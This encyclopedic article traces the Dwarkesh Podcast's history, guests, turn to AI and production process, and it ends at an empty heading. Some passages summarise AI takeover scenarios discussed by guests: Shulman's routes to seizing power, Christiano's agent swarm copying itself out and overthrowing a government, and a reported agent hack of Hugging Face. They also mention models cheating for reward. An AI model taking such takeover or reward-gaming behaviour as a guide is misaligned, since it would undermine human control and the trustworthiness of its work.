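# The Dwarkesh Podcast: from The Lunar Society to a leading AI interview show

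## How a student started The Lunar Society, 2020 to 2022

The Dwarkesh Podcast is a long-form interview show that Dwarkesh Patel hosts and runs from San Francisco. The *Dwarkesh Podcast* feed, which has the slogan "Deeply researched interviews", listed 142 episodes by 1 October 2026. The newest was a conversation with a military historian about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. The show is better known for its interviews about artificial intelligence, which earned Patel a place on TIME's list of the 100 most influential people in the field (*Dwarkesh Patel*, 2024). A few terms recur in those interviews. An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their makers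 and users intend.

### The email to Bryan Caplan

In the spring of 2020, Patel was a 19-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. He was bored and taking classes online because of the Covid pandemic. Without an introduction, he wrote to Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, whose economics department is known for being strongly libertarian. Patel told him how three of Caplan's books had changed his thinking about immigration, education and how many children to have. Caplan wrote back encouragingly, and after more messages Patel asked him for a podcast interview. The fullest account of their correspondence is a New York Times profile from April 2026, which Caplan quoted at length in *My Dwarkesh Story*.

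In *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), a profile published by the financial technology company Mercury, Patel recalled that Caplan "assumed I had an actual podcast" when he agreed to be interviewed. Patel had neither a podcast nor a name for one. He then spent a week reading anything of Caplan's that might matter, a habit he kept. Caplan noticed the difference, and told the New York Times that the student came with "his own close-reading questions".

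Patel recorded the conversation in his dorm room and released it on 22 May 2020 under the title "Nurturing Orphaned Ideas". It ran for about an hour and covered open borders, universal basic income, appeasement, China, the education system and the two books Caplan planned to write next. The release date appears in *The Lunar Society*, Patel's original episode list on the hosting service Anchor, though some later accounts wrongly put the start of the show in 2021. Further evidence comes from The Roots of Progress' *The Lunar Society with Dwarkesh Patel*, where Jason Crawford, whose episode came out in August 2020, told readers about "a new podcast" by a student in Austin.

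Patel explained the name years later in a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. The Lunar Society of Birmingham was an informal dining club of the late 18th century, whose members met around the full moon because the light made the journey home safer. They included the steam-engine partners James Watt and Matthew Boulton, the physician Erasmus Darwin, the chemist Joseph Priestley and the potter Josiah Wedgwood. They discussed engines, chemistry, abolition and school reform. The society appealed to Patel because its members were debating the Industrial Revolution while it was still taking shape. He wanted his show to hold the same kind of debate about the present.

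He wrote that explanation after he had renamed the show and made AI his main subject, so part of the parallel may be hindsight. The early episodes still fit it, though in 2020 and 2021 they mostly discussed a revolution that had failed to arrive. Caleb Watney's episode opens with the slowing of America's "innovation engine", Alex Tabarrok's has a chapter on declining research productivity, and Byrne Hobart's begins with stagnation as his "one big idea".

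### The first 18 guests

Between May 2020 and October 2021, Patel released 18 numbered episodes. Several guests write about many subjects, so sorting them by field takes some judgement, but the economists stand out however the guests are sorted.

| Field | Guests, in order of appearance | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Bryan Caplan, Tyler Cowen, Robin Hanson, Alex Tabarrok (all of George Mason University), David Friedman | 5 |
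| Computing | Paul Frazee, Scott Aaronson, Robert Martin | 3 |
| Philosophy | Charlie Jungheim, Matjaž Leonardis, Michael Huemer | 3 |
| Progress, innovation policy and how science works | Jason Crawford, Caleb Watney, the pseudonymous blogger Roger's Bacon | 3 |
| Other writers | Charles Murray (social science), Scott Young (self-education), Sarah Fitz-Claridge (child-rearing), Byrne Hobart (finance) | 4 |

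None of them was an academic historian, though the show later covered a lot of history. The closest were Crawford, who wrote about the history of technology, and Murray, who had written a book on the great achievers of the past.

Four of the first nine guests were economists from the same department at George Mason University. Patel told Mercury that Caplan liked his interview enough to recommend the show to Cowen. Cowen directs the university's Mercatus Center, a research institute, and writes the widely read blog *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok. He was the fourth guest, on 10 July, seven weeks after the first episode. Hanson followed at the end of August and Tabarrok in October.

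Chance also helped. Caplan and his sons spent a couple of months that summer in Austin at the home of Steve Kuhn, a billionaire who had run a hedge fund and founded Major League Pickleball. Patel had lunch with Caplan nearly every day and joined the household for pickleball, discussion evenings and role-playing games, including one Caplan had written around two characters from the television series *Breaking Bad*. Tabarrok vouched for these George Mason details in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh!*. Patel also designed the test version of Caplan's blog. It is unclear how much the friendship mattered. Caplan thought Patel "probably would have done just as well without me", but acknowledged that his own help might have made the difference.

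Patel found other guests through his university and his reading. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, had taught him at Austin. Another group of guests shared an interest in the physicist David Deutsch and in Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that knowledge grows when people criticise and discard their guesses. Jungheim made YouTube videos about both men's ideas, and Leonardis had written a paper with Deutsch. Deutsch came on the show in January 2022. It is unclear whether anyone introduced him to Patel, as Caplan had introduced Cowen, but Patel had already spoken to his co-author.

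According to the episode notes, guests gave advice to young people in 12 of the 18 episodes. Several chapter headings specify a 20-year-old, and Patel, who was 20 or about to turn 20, was asking for himself. In *AMA*, a 2025 question-and-answer episode, he said that he did the podcast in college to work out what he wanted to do with his life, and that the podcast itself was not the plan.

Patel released 13 episodes in the six months to 28 November 2020, then none until 28 May 2021. He released only five in all of 2021. He has described the show in this period as something he did alongside his degree, which may fully explain the gap.

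AI was a minor topic, and none of the 18 titles contains the term. In the 13 episodes that have chapter headings with times, the chapters on AI or automation total about 21 minutes. Robert Martin, a veteran programmer known as Uncle Bob, began with nearly nine minutes on whether programming could be automated. Watney spent five minutes on big technology companies and AI, and Friedman spent seven on automation. Hanson had written *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of human minds copied into computers, but his episode's chapter headings are mostly about hidden motives, conversation, academia and remote work.

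Today's feed gives a different count of the early episodes. Patel's later listing, *Dwarkesh Podcast*, has 15 because it omits the episodes with Jungheim, Frazee and Roger's Bacon.

### More episodes, and the first historians

The show released episodes more often in 2022. Play Podcasts' episode directory, *Dwarkesh Podcast*, lists at least 25 for that year and five for 2021. The guests also became more varied. Patel interviewed a geneticist, a former Wall Street trader and a founder of a prediction market (a site where people bet on future events). He spoke with an engineer about carbon capture and a blogger about why construction stays expensive. Caplan returned twice, and Cowen and Hobart once each.

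The podcast's first guests on history were not historians. In April 2022 Patel and Pradyu Prasad, a fellow blogger and podcaster, discussed a biography of the Japanese emperor Hirohito. Jimmy Soni came on the same month to talk about his history of PayPal, and in May the science writer Ananyo Bhattacharya discussed his biography of the mathematician John von Neumann. The first history professor was Alexander Mikaberidze of Louisiana State University, who spoke about the Napoleonic Wars on 13 July. Patel brought his usual interests to that interview, which includes a chapter on whether Napoleon would have made a good startup founder. By autumn he had also interviewed Charles Mann, the author of popular histories of the Americas. In November he interviewed Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, about the city planner Robert Moses, in an episode that also has a chapter on Moses as a startup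 founder.

In July and August 2022, Patel interviewed four adherents of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. He flew to the Bahamas to interview Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to the movement's causes, and asked him how he spotted talent and why great founders do difficult things. Fin Moorhouse and Joseph Carlsmith followed, and then Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. FTX collapsed that November. Within weeks Patel asked Hobart what had happened there, and in December Bethany McLean, the first reporter to question Enron's earnings, compared FTX with Enron on the show.

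The podcast also began the year by discussing AI. Deutsch's episode starts with the question of whether AIs will be smarter than humans, and Patel published a post arguing against Deutsch's answer.

### Small grants and a plan to quit

Patel graduated in December 2021. He had put off applying for jobs and was "totally unsure of what to do next", as he wrote in a 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Around this time Anil Varanasi, a co-founder of the network company Meter and a former student of Caplan's, asked what it would cost for Patel to do the podcast and his blog full time for six months. Patel said $10,000, and Varanasi paid it. Patel thought of this as a high bid, since he was living with his parents in Texas and had almost no expenses.

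The New York Times dated the offer differently, reporting that Varanasi got in touch when Patel had published a couple of blog posts and a single episode. The second episode came out 18 days after the first, so this would put the offer between 22 May and 9 June 2020. That is plausible, since Varanasi was a former student of Caplan's and could easily have found the show through Caplan's episode. Caplan and Tabarrok both quoted the Times passage, but they add little support for the date. Caplan remembered nothing about Varanasi's part, and Tabarrok vouched only for the George Mason influence.

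Patel's own dating is more likely. Funding six months of full-time work makes more sense for a new graduate than for a second-year student with 18 months of classes left. Patel also recalled an audience of a few hundred at the time, which would be a lot for one episode by an unknown host. He remembered getting another small grant a month later, then praise from Jeff Bezos, then nearly giving up for a long period, during which he moved to San Francisco. That sequence fits a start in the winter of 2021–22 much better than one in the spring of 2020. Varanasi may have begun listening in 2020 and paid later, and the profile may have conflated the two.

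The second grant came from Effective Ideas, a programme that also ran a blog prize, which Patel discussed with Moorhouse on the show in July 2022. In the 2025 episode, Patel also thanked his friend Leopold Aschenbrenner for money from a foundation that Aschenbrenner ran at the time, which may have been the same grant. Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI and started an AI investment fund.

A third came from Cowen. The Mercatus Center (2018) had set up Emergent Ventures with $1 million from the Thiel Foundation to back people with ambitious ideas at an early stage through fellowships and grants. In April 2022, Marginal Revolution's *Emergent Ventures winners, 19th cohort* (2022) listed 14 awards, including one to Patel for "podcasting and general career support", but did not give the amount. Five months later, Cowen returned to the show and discussed how he picks the winners. In February 2024,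 Patel was still using grants like this one to pay for a room in a shared San Francisco house.

Kuhn instead offered to invest in the podcast in return for a share of it. He told the New York Times that even at that age Patel "in some ways commanded the room".

Patel first gained wide attention with a blog post he published a couple of months after receiving Varanasi's money. It was about the *annus mirabilis*, or miracle year, in which a scientist makes several great discoveries. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos shared it on Twitter. As Patel recalled to Mercury, Bezos called him thoughtful and thought-provoking and told him to keep going. Patel's parents, who considered the podcast a distraction, wondered whether Bezos might get him a job at Amazon. Patel later called the post his first big success, but said he had made several attempts and one of them "caught the right guy's attention".

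Bezos's praise kept the podcast going for another couple of months. For at least another year, Patel still planned to end it and start a company. He moved to San Francisco and built demos of GPT wrappers, simple products on top of an existing language model, and kept telling himself that he would stop after the next interview he was excited about. "I was 2 months away from quitting the podcast for 2 years", he wrote in 2024. In about 2023 Varanasi, his first backer, told him, only partly joking, that backing him with the $10,000 was one of his biggest regrets, because it had kept Patel on a tiny podcast when he could have been doing something more ambitious.

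## How the show turned to AI and changed its name

While Patel was still thinking of quitting, AI was a side topic on his show. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode notes for July to December 2022 cover 16 interviews, none of them mainly about AI, though some included a chapter on it. MacAskill discussed AI and the centralisation of power, and the construction blogger Brian Potter discussed its effect on building. Hobart discussed AI timelines, meaning a person's estimates of when AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts in every field) will arrive. A year later, Patel had interviewed senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as a writer who wanted all three companies to stop developing AI.

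### The AI guests, 2023 to 2026

Patel released his first AI interview of 2023 on 3 January, with Holden Karnofsky, co-head of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Patel asked him whether he regretted the foundation's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Patel then went to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to interview Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and co-founder. The 47-minute episode, released on 27 March, covered how far off AGI was, leaks and spies, and the difficulty of aligning AI smarter than people.

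Ten days later, the show ran a four-hour interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They recorded it the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's call for a halt to AI development. Patel wrote in the episode notes that he had tried to find reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky "explained why I was wrong". But the same notes direct listeners to a debate about why Patel still thought doom was unlikely.

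Carl Shulman, a researcher little known outside the field, affected him more. "No part of my worldview is the same after talking with Carl Shulman", Patel wrote. He released their conversation of nearly six hours as two episodes, on 14 and 26 June. The first is about an intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AIs take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. In the second, Shulman goes through ways an AI could seize power, such as threatening to release bioweapons, hacking physical infrastructure or offering technology to countries that cooperate.

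Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed on 8 August. Much of his episode is about scaling, or improving AI models by training them with more computing power and data. In the last week of October, Patel released interviews with Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind who expected AGI around 2028, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher.

In 2024 the guests included the heads of much larger companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appeared in February and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in April. Aschenbrenner, the friend who had helped fund the show, appeared on 4 June. He predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China for superintelligence. His episode runs four and a half hours, the longest of the 100 released between March 2023 and October 2026. A week later François Chollet argued that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would not lead to AGI. He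 and Mike Knoop were launching a $1 million prize for a different approach. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had foreseen the course of AI while living on $12,000 a year, appeared in November.

In 2025 Patel again released opposing forecasts close together. On 3 April he released an interview with Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of an intelligence explosion. Two weeks later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explained why they thought AGI was 30 years away. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, appeared in February and November. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said AGI was a decade away. Sutskever, by then running his own company, SSI, returned in November and said the field was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research.

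Karpathy's interview was unusual, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in December 2025, because Karpathy had nothing to promote and could speak openly about research. Everyone else of that standing Patel knew of had to keep quiet about something. This lack of openness is a weakness of the show's guest list, which now includes many company heads.

The 2026 run began on 5 February with Elon Musk, who discussed a plan for data centres in space. Amodei returned eight days later, and Patel summed up his view as AGI being only a few years away. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared on 15 April. By late summer recursive self-improvement was a regular subject. Researchers debated how close it was on 11 September, and Noam Brown discussed it on 17 September, along with alignment and swarms of AI agents. Shulman had talked about AI cyberattacks as a possibility in 2023, and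 on 1 September 2026 Ajeya Cotra spent more than two hours discussing an actual one, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### How much of the show is about AI

Since 2023, AI has been the main subject of about half the interviews.

| Year | Interviews | Mainly about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 2024 | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 2025 | 31 | 14 | 45% |
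| 2026, to 30 October | 23 | 15 | 65% |

The interviews and dates come from the Dwarkesh Podcast feed, which starts on 22 March 2023, and from episode notes for the earlier weeks of that year. The totals for 2023 and 2025 match the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sitemap* pages for those years. The count includes Shulman's two parts as separate interviews and excludes narrated essays and the 2025 question-and-answer episode. An interview counts as an AI interview if its title or notes present AI, the companies that build it or computer chips as the main subject.

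Some episodes are hard to classify. Excluding three episodes on chips in general would make the AI share 50% in 2024 and 57% in 2026. Nat Friedman's interview in March 2023 covered both AI and the reading of ancient scrolls, and including it would raise the 2023 share to 45%. Titles can also mislead, because Patel has renamed old episodes. The original title of Sutskever's first interview mentioned spies, Microsoft and Taiwan, but it is now "Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence".

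The sharpest change came at the start of 2023. AI's share of interviews fell in 2025, even though the number of AI interviews rose from nine to 14, because Patel released nearly twice as many interviews as the year before. Seven of them were with one historian, Sarah Paine of the Naval War College. The figures leave out the essays he reads aloud on the same feed. He released two in 2024, five in 2025 and seven in the first ten months of 2026, and 11 of the 14 were about AI.

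The show continued to interview historians and scientists after it turned to AI. In a December 2024 hiring notice, Patel said he wanted both to find "the David Reichs and Sarah Paines of every field" and to provide the best coverage of AGI as it emerged. Reich, who studies ancient DNA, appeared in 2024 and again in 2026. Other guests in 2026 included the mathematician Terence Tao, the historian Ada Palmer (twice) and the physicist Adam Brown, who taught general relativity from scratch.

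Patel felt some urgency about interviewing the older scholars. In his 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he left himself a note to reach Robert Caro, the biographer of Robert Moses and Lyndon Johnson. He released his interview with Caro on 30 October 2026, when Caro was 91. The episode's chapters include how Caro gets people to talk and whether America needs a little more of Moses today.

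### Why Patel turned to AI

Patel says he turned to AI because it touches every other subject. He has called it "the most multidisciplinary and intellectually stimulating topic", and he brought it into interviews about other subjects. In May 2023 Richard Rhodes, the historian of the atomic bomb, spent six minutes comparing AI with the Manhattan Project. That November Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, spent ten minutes discussing Bismarck's career as a case of misalignment.

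Patel often did more than his guests to connect their subjects to AI. In his December 2025 post, he complained that social scientists would not speculate about what their work implied for a civilisation of AIs, and that historians were reluctant to consider how events might have gone differently. He admitted it was absurd to expect bold theories from a scholar thinking about AGI for the first time.

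He wrote that post almost three years after the show turned to AI, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in early 2023. His notes on Shulman are better evidence because he wrote them at the time. In them he describes a change in his whole outlook, but he had already interviewed Karnofsky, Sutskever and Yudkowsky by then, so Shulman probably deepened an interest that was already shaping the show.

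The release of ChatGPT may well explain why Patel began to give whole episodes to AI when he did, since millions of people suddenly wanted to hear about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Karnofsky's interview came out five weeks later. Sutskever's came out less than two weeks after the release of GPT-4, a more capable model. But Patel was interested in AI before ChatGPT. He had disputed Deutsch's views on it in January 2022, and that August he asked Carlsmith how much computing power it would take to match a human brain.

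San Francisco made the change easier. Patel already lived there, and OpenAI's chief scientist worked in the same city.

It is harder to tell how much Patel's friendships with researchers mattered at the start. The AI researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas first appeared on the show in March 2024, and that June Patel called Bricken a "good friend and former podcast guest". Both returned for a second interview in 2025 and also joined the question-and-answer episode. Those dates suggest that friendship helped keep guests coming, but do not show that it brought the first ones. The clearest exception is Aschenbrenner, who had supported the show long before his own interview.

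### From The Lunar Society to the Dwarkesh Podcast

Patel changed the name because people kept mistaking The Lunar Society for a cryptocurrency show. Crypto traders say "to the moon" when they hope a price will soar. The guests may have added to the confusion. After the 2022 episodes on Bankman-Fried and FTX, Patel interviewed Marc Andreessen in February 2023, in a conversation that included a 13-minute debate about crypto. In March he interviewed Brett Harrison, the former president of FTX's American branch.

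The exact date of the change is not known. Patel welcomed Yudkowsky to "the Lunar Society" in the interview he released in April 2023. On 22 June another podcaster, in *Ep 49* (2023), still introduced him as the host of the Lunar Society Podcast. The notes for his 12 July episode contain a coffee company's discount link ending in "lunar", though the link could easily have stayed in use after the name changed.

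After that there is less evidence. In the August transcript Patel thanks Amodei for coming on "the podcast", without naming it, and he welcomes Christiano the same way in October. The new name appears on the listening service Metacast's copy of the August episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), and on Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* (2023). Such services can update a show's name on old episodes, so neither copy proves that the name had changed by then. Patel most likely made the change between late June and the end of 2023, and he was using the new name in 2024.

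That puts the name change in the same year as the turn to AI, but Patel has never linked the two. The new name suited a show that now covered subjects from ancient DNA to computer chips, connected by his curiosity.

### Paul Christiano in 2023 and 2026

Because Patel invites guests back and publishes dated transcripts, listeners can follow how an expert's views change. Christiano is a good example.

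On 31 October 2023, Patel released an interview with Paul Christiano that runs for just over three hours. At the time, Christiano headed the Alignment Research Center, which was working with the big AI labs to identify when models would become too unsafe to scale further. He had previously led a team at OpenAI that invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the company's board.

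Patel called Christiano's timelines "relatively modest" and summarised them as a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano expected AI to develop very fast unless people coordinated to slow it, and worried that society would have to make decisions just as fast. He wanted to separate the pace of those decisions from the pace of AI development. He thought it was possible to reach a future in which AIs ran companies and even fought wars on behalf of humans, while people took generations to decide whether to hand over more control. He thought a lab should not have built an AI if it could cope with that AI only by letting it take charge of the world.

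His practical proposals in 2023 were gradual. He was leading a push for labs to adopt responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to specific safeguards before training or releasing more dangerous models. He also favoured laws against particular harmful uses, with international agreements where a technology made destruction easier than defence. His research was on a new kind of proof that might explain why a model behaves as it does.

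Patel released the second interview, *Paul Christiano*, on 16 November 2026. By then Christiano had led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He led the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. He now gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

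Christiano had once given 15% to a period of about seven years, and now gave 30% to the next 12 months. The shift is large, although the numbers are not strictly comparable because Patel's 2023 summary does not specify what would arrive by 2030 or 2040.

His reasoning begins with AI labs automating their own research. More and better AI researchers then speed up progress until people can no longer control what they are building. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the scenario Christiano described, in which a swarm of AI agents inside a company takes control of it and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet, then overthrow the US government.

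Christiano did not think the labs could rely on slowing down when they saw trouble, because their security was too weak. A rival such as China could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and continue developing it. He therefore wanted labs to pause work on better methods of building AI until they could protect their weights and research secrets. This was much more drastic than the policies he had promoted in 2023.

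He was not confident about alignment either. He thought that better grading of models' work and fixes for the ways they cheat to earn rewards in training might be enough for the next few generations. But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The remaining hope was that AIs would solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion.

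The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. The 2023 transcript supports him, since it already covers fast development and the danger of losing control. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz placed Christiano among many people who revised their dates after a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Christiano also made his case in three days of public talks on the same theme.

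### Kokotajlo and Erdil meet

Eleven days later Patel brought together Erdil and Kokotajlo, who had given very different forecasts as guests in April 2025. He introduced Erdil as a researcher at Google DeepMind and Kokotajlo as one of the authors at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Patel (2026) said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate but found more agreement than he had thought likely.

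They differed most on whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. The gap came mainly from their views on a "software-only singularity", in which AI research speeds up without more computing power or new real-world data. Better AIs would use the same resources more efficiently to build still better AIs, and this loop could fit ten years of progress into about six months. Erdil did not think the evidence justified much confidence that the loop would run that far.

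Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that labs would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected current weaknesses, such as how much data models need in order to learn, to disappear fairly quickly after that. He said people would probably lose control to misaligned AIs unless AI companies slowed down substantially, but he corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead within a few years.

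Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In April 2025, he and Besiroglu had put AGI 30 years away, around 2055. If the two terms mean roughly the same thing, Erdil, the more sceptical of the two guests, had brought his forecast forward by about 15 years in 19 months.

Unlike Christiano, he still thought it was too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance was high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a global treaty. They also discussed how well the fairly good behaviour of current AIs predicts the way much more powerful ones would treat people. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence, while Erdil predicted AIs that could beat any video game on Steam and robots that could fold laundry at about human speed.

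## How episodes are made and paid for

Patel turns down most of the people who ask to come on his show, including influential ones. In his 2024 progress update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he chooses guests by whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparing for them, rather than whether he wants to chat with them for two hours, because the preparation takes far more of his time than the interview.

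Patel often reads about a subject before he finds a guest, and he thinks a good episode depends on what he was reading six months earlier. He had been reading about the Second World War and military history for months when he asked on Twitter whom he should interview about the war. The essayist Tanner Greer recommended Sarah Paine.

In a talk at a technology conference, Patel said the best guests borrow analogies from other subjects, according to Mercury's *Dwarkesh Patel’s lessons for founders* (2025). He complained that too much science and history content is about the personalities of discoverers, when he would rather hear about the discoveries.

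### Two weeks of preparation

To prepare for an interview, Patel reads the guest's books, papers and past interviews, and talks to others in the field. He told Mercury that before interviewing Hassabis, he read most of DeepMind's papers from the previous couple of years and spoke to a dozen AI researchers. Before interviewing Sutskever, he coded a transformer, the design behind today's language models. He never uses most of what he learns, but in his interview with David Reich, a footnote he remembered from one of Reich's papers turned the conversation to the timeline of human evolution.

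In 2024 three friends began tutoring Patel: Basil Halperin in economics, Kevin Kiningham in computer hardware and Adam Scherlis in physics. He found their reading lists as valuable as the lessons. He also makes flashcards to test himself on what he has read, and regrets preparing some episodes without them because he has forgotten much of what he learned. He published his cards for *What will computer chips look like in 2045?*, an October 2026 episode on chipmaking, so that listeners could use them.

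Patel gets some of his best material from friends. In the 2025 question-and-answer episode, he told Trenton Bricken that everything on the podcast came from ideas that Bricken and a couple of others gave him, in a group chat and in person. That was surely an exaggeration, but Bricken and Sholto Douglas both worked at Anthropic, so people at an AI lab were helping to shape his questions about the labs.

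Writing also helps Patel prepare. He thought his AI interviews became far better after he wrote an essay on scaling. He wondered whether he should spend the two weeks writing his own view of the most interesting question in a guest's field, then ask the guest to explain why he was wrong. He has also paid for original research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he described a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data had done more than better model designs to improve the first stage of training language models. Patel estimated that the computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000.

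Nearly all of this account comes from Patel himself. Mercury, which published two of the pieces about his methods, has also advertised on the show. Listeners can judge his questions, but they have to take his word for how many hours he spends preparing them.

### From recording to transcript

Patel travels for some interviews and records others in a studio. If a recording is too poor to release, he loses a couple of weeks of preparation, travel and production. In 2024 he said this was why he took few risks on unknown guests who might freeze on camera.

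Patel interviewed the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen in person in August 2024, but Branwen did not want any audio or video of himself published. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen calls the released version a re-enactment. According to the introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Gwern*, Patel's friend Chris Painter spoke Branwen's words, and the video showed an invented face.

By March 2025 Patel had three or four editors. He had found some of them through a competition to make clips from the show. One had been a farmer in Argentina, one was a first-year mathematics student in Sri Lanka, one had edited for a channel owned by the YouTuber MrBeast, and one was a film director in the Czech Republic who made AI animations. Patel said he had since raised their pay about tenfold. The clips matter to him because he credits YouTube Shorts, the site's short-video format, with at least half of the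 podcast's growth.

In September 2026 Patel described the next steps in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. An editor posts a rough cut in the team's chat, and Patel writes notes on it. Grok Bot, an AI agent from Elon Musk's xAI, then matches the notes to moments in the transcript, suggests edits based on a file of Patel's preferences and picks possible clips for him to review on his phone. This description comes from an advertisement for Grok Bot, so it is better evidence of how the team works than of how well the software works. Two months later Patel said that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but could not be his video editor.

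The finished transcript appears on the show's website, divided into chapters. It has many links that explain who people are and what technical terms mean, including terms Patel leaves unexplained in the conversation.

Patel deliberately avoids stopping to explain technical points. After recording with Douglas and Bricken in March 2024, he warned them that the episode might be too technical to be popular, but it went viral. He concluded that people wanted the conversation he would have with his guests at dinner, and that interrupting it to explain things for the audience was "annoying and patronizing". He thought listeners learned better by immersion, as people do with a language.

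One listener disagreed strongly in a comment under the update, saying they often had no time to pause and look things up, liked hearing how experts put things, and had never felt patronised. Other listeners wrote blog posts and made flashcards to explain the Douglas and Bricken episode. Patel was pleased, but these study aids also support the listener's objection, since people make them for things that are hard to follow. His book of interview excerpts, *The Scaling Era*, has definitions and commentary in the margins.

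### What the audience figures show

In the 2024 update, Patel reported that Paine was his most popular guest, although few people outside her field had known of her before. The Douglas and Bricken episode had also done better than the previous two, both with famous chief executives. These were probably Hassabis and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who were both on the show that winter.

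As of March 2025, Paine was still first, followed by Reich, then Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg. Patel expected Douglas and Bricken or Leopold Aschenbrenner to come next, followed by the heads of the AI labs. He said big names did not matter much for what he was trying to do.

Patel's rankings show that a little-known expert can attract more people than a famous executive, at least on his show, but fame may still make a difference. He gave no audience numbers, and two of the world's best-known executives came right behind Paine and Reich in his 2025 list. Paine had also recorded several long episodes by then, which would raise her total when he counted minutes watched. The only obscure scholars he invites are those whose work already impresses him, so his results are weak evidence of how others would do. The rankings also don't show how many of Paine's viewers first came to the show for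 Zuckerberg.

### The search for more time

Patel said he released an episode every two weeks in 2024, but his 16 interviews that year average about one every three weeks. He blamed the pace on his other work, not a shortage of guests. Less than half of his to-do list was reading or writing, and the rest was advertising, editing, arranging shoots and following up with people. He thought he could record two episodes a week if someone else handled the rest, or one if he also made time to write. Because of the slow pace, he had already missed the chance to interview James Scott, who wrote *Seeing Like a State* and had died a month earlier, before Patel had invited him.

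Patel's producer at the time was a student about to start his second year of university. Patel said that without him there would be one episode a month, but the summer break was ending and the show needed a replacement. Patel spent a year looking for someone to run the business and received nearly 1,000 applications. He hired Max Farrens, Bricken's childhood best friend, on a personal recommendation. Several other leading candidates had also come through people Patel knew, and he was surprised by how little his public platform had helped.

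Output rose after that. The 31 interviews of 2025 came out about 12 days apart, and the 23 released by 30 October 2026 came out about 13 days apart. Some of the credit probably belongs to Farrens and some to Paine, who did much of the talking in her 2025 lectures on subjects she had studied for decades. Patel has never reached one interview a week. By late 2025 he had another explanation, that there were not 52 people like Andrej Karpathy in the world to invite each year.

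In 2026 Farrens is the general manager and also works on the content. He helped write Patel's essay on Robert Caro's biographies, and in a November episode he raised listeners' objections with Patel, starting with a listener's question about whether Patel had a real job. Patel still describes the team as small. That August he was looking for another editor, and in *Dylan Patel* (2026) he said Grok Bot had drawn up a shortlist by searching his messages and the credits of documentaries he liked.

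### Lectures and debates

Patel has also moved away from the plain interview. Paine gave a second series of history lectures on the show between July and December 2025. In the spring of 2026, according to the episode notes on Play Podcasts, guests began teaching technical subjects at a blackboard. Reiner Pope, the head of the chip company MatX, used equations and public prices to work out how AI labs train and run their models. Eric Jang then showed how to build AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Pope returned in May to explain chips, starting with the logic gates they are made of.

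These lectures partly address the listener's objection from 2024. Patel still warned that Pope's first lecture was technical and urged people to stick with it, but a lecture that starts from logic gates leaves listeners much less to look up. For the October episode on chipmaking, he spent two days touring Intel's most advanced factory, and his team animated the parts that were hard to picture.

The researcher debates address a different problem, the secrecy of the leading labs. In September 2026 Patel invited John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill because they worked at fairly open companies and could speak on the record. A debate also lets guests with technical knowledge question each other, though the September guests were all friends of his and agreed on much, as did Kokotajlo and Erdil in November.

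### Advertising and subscriptions

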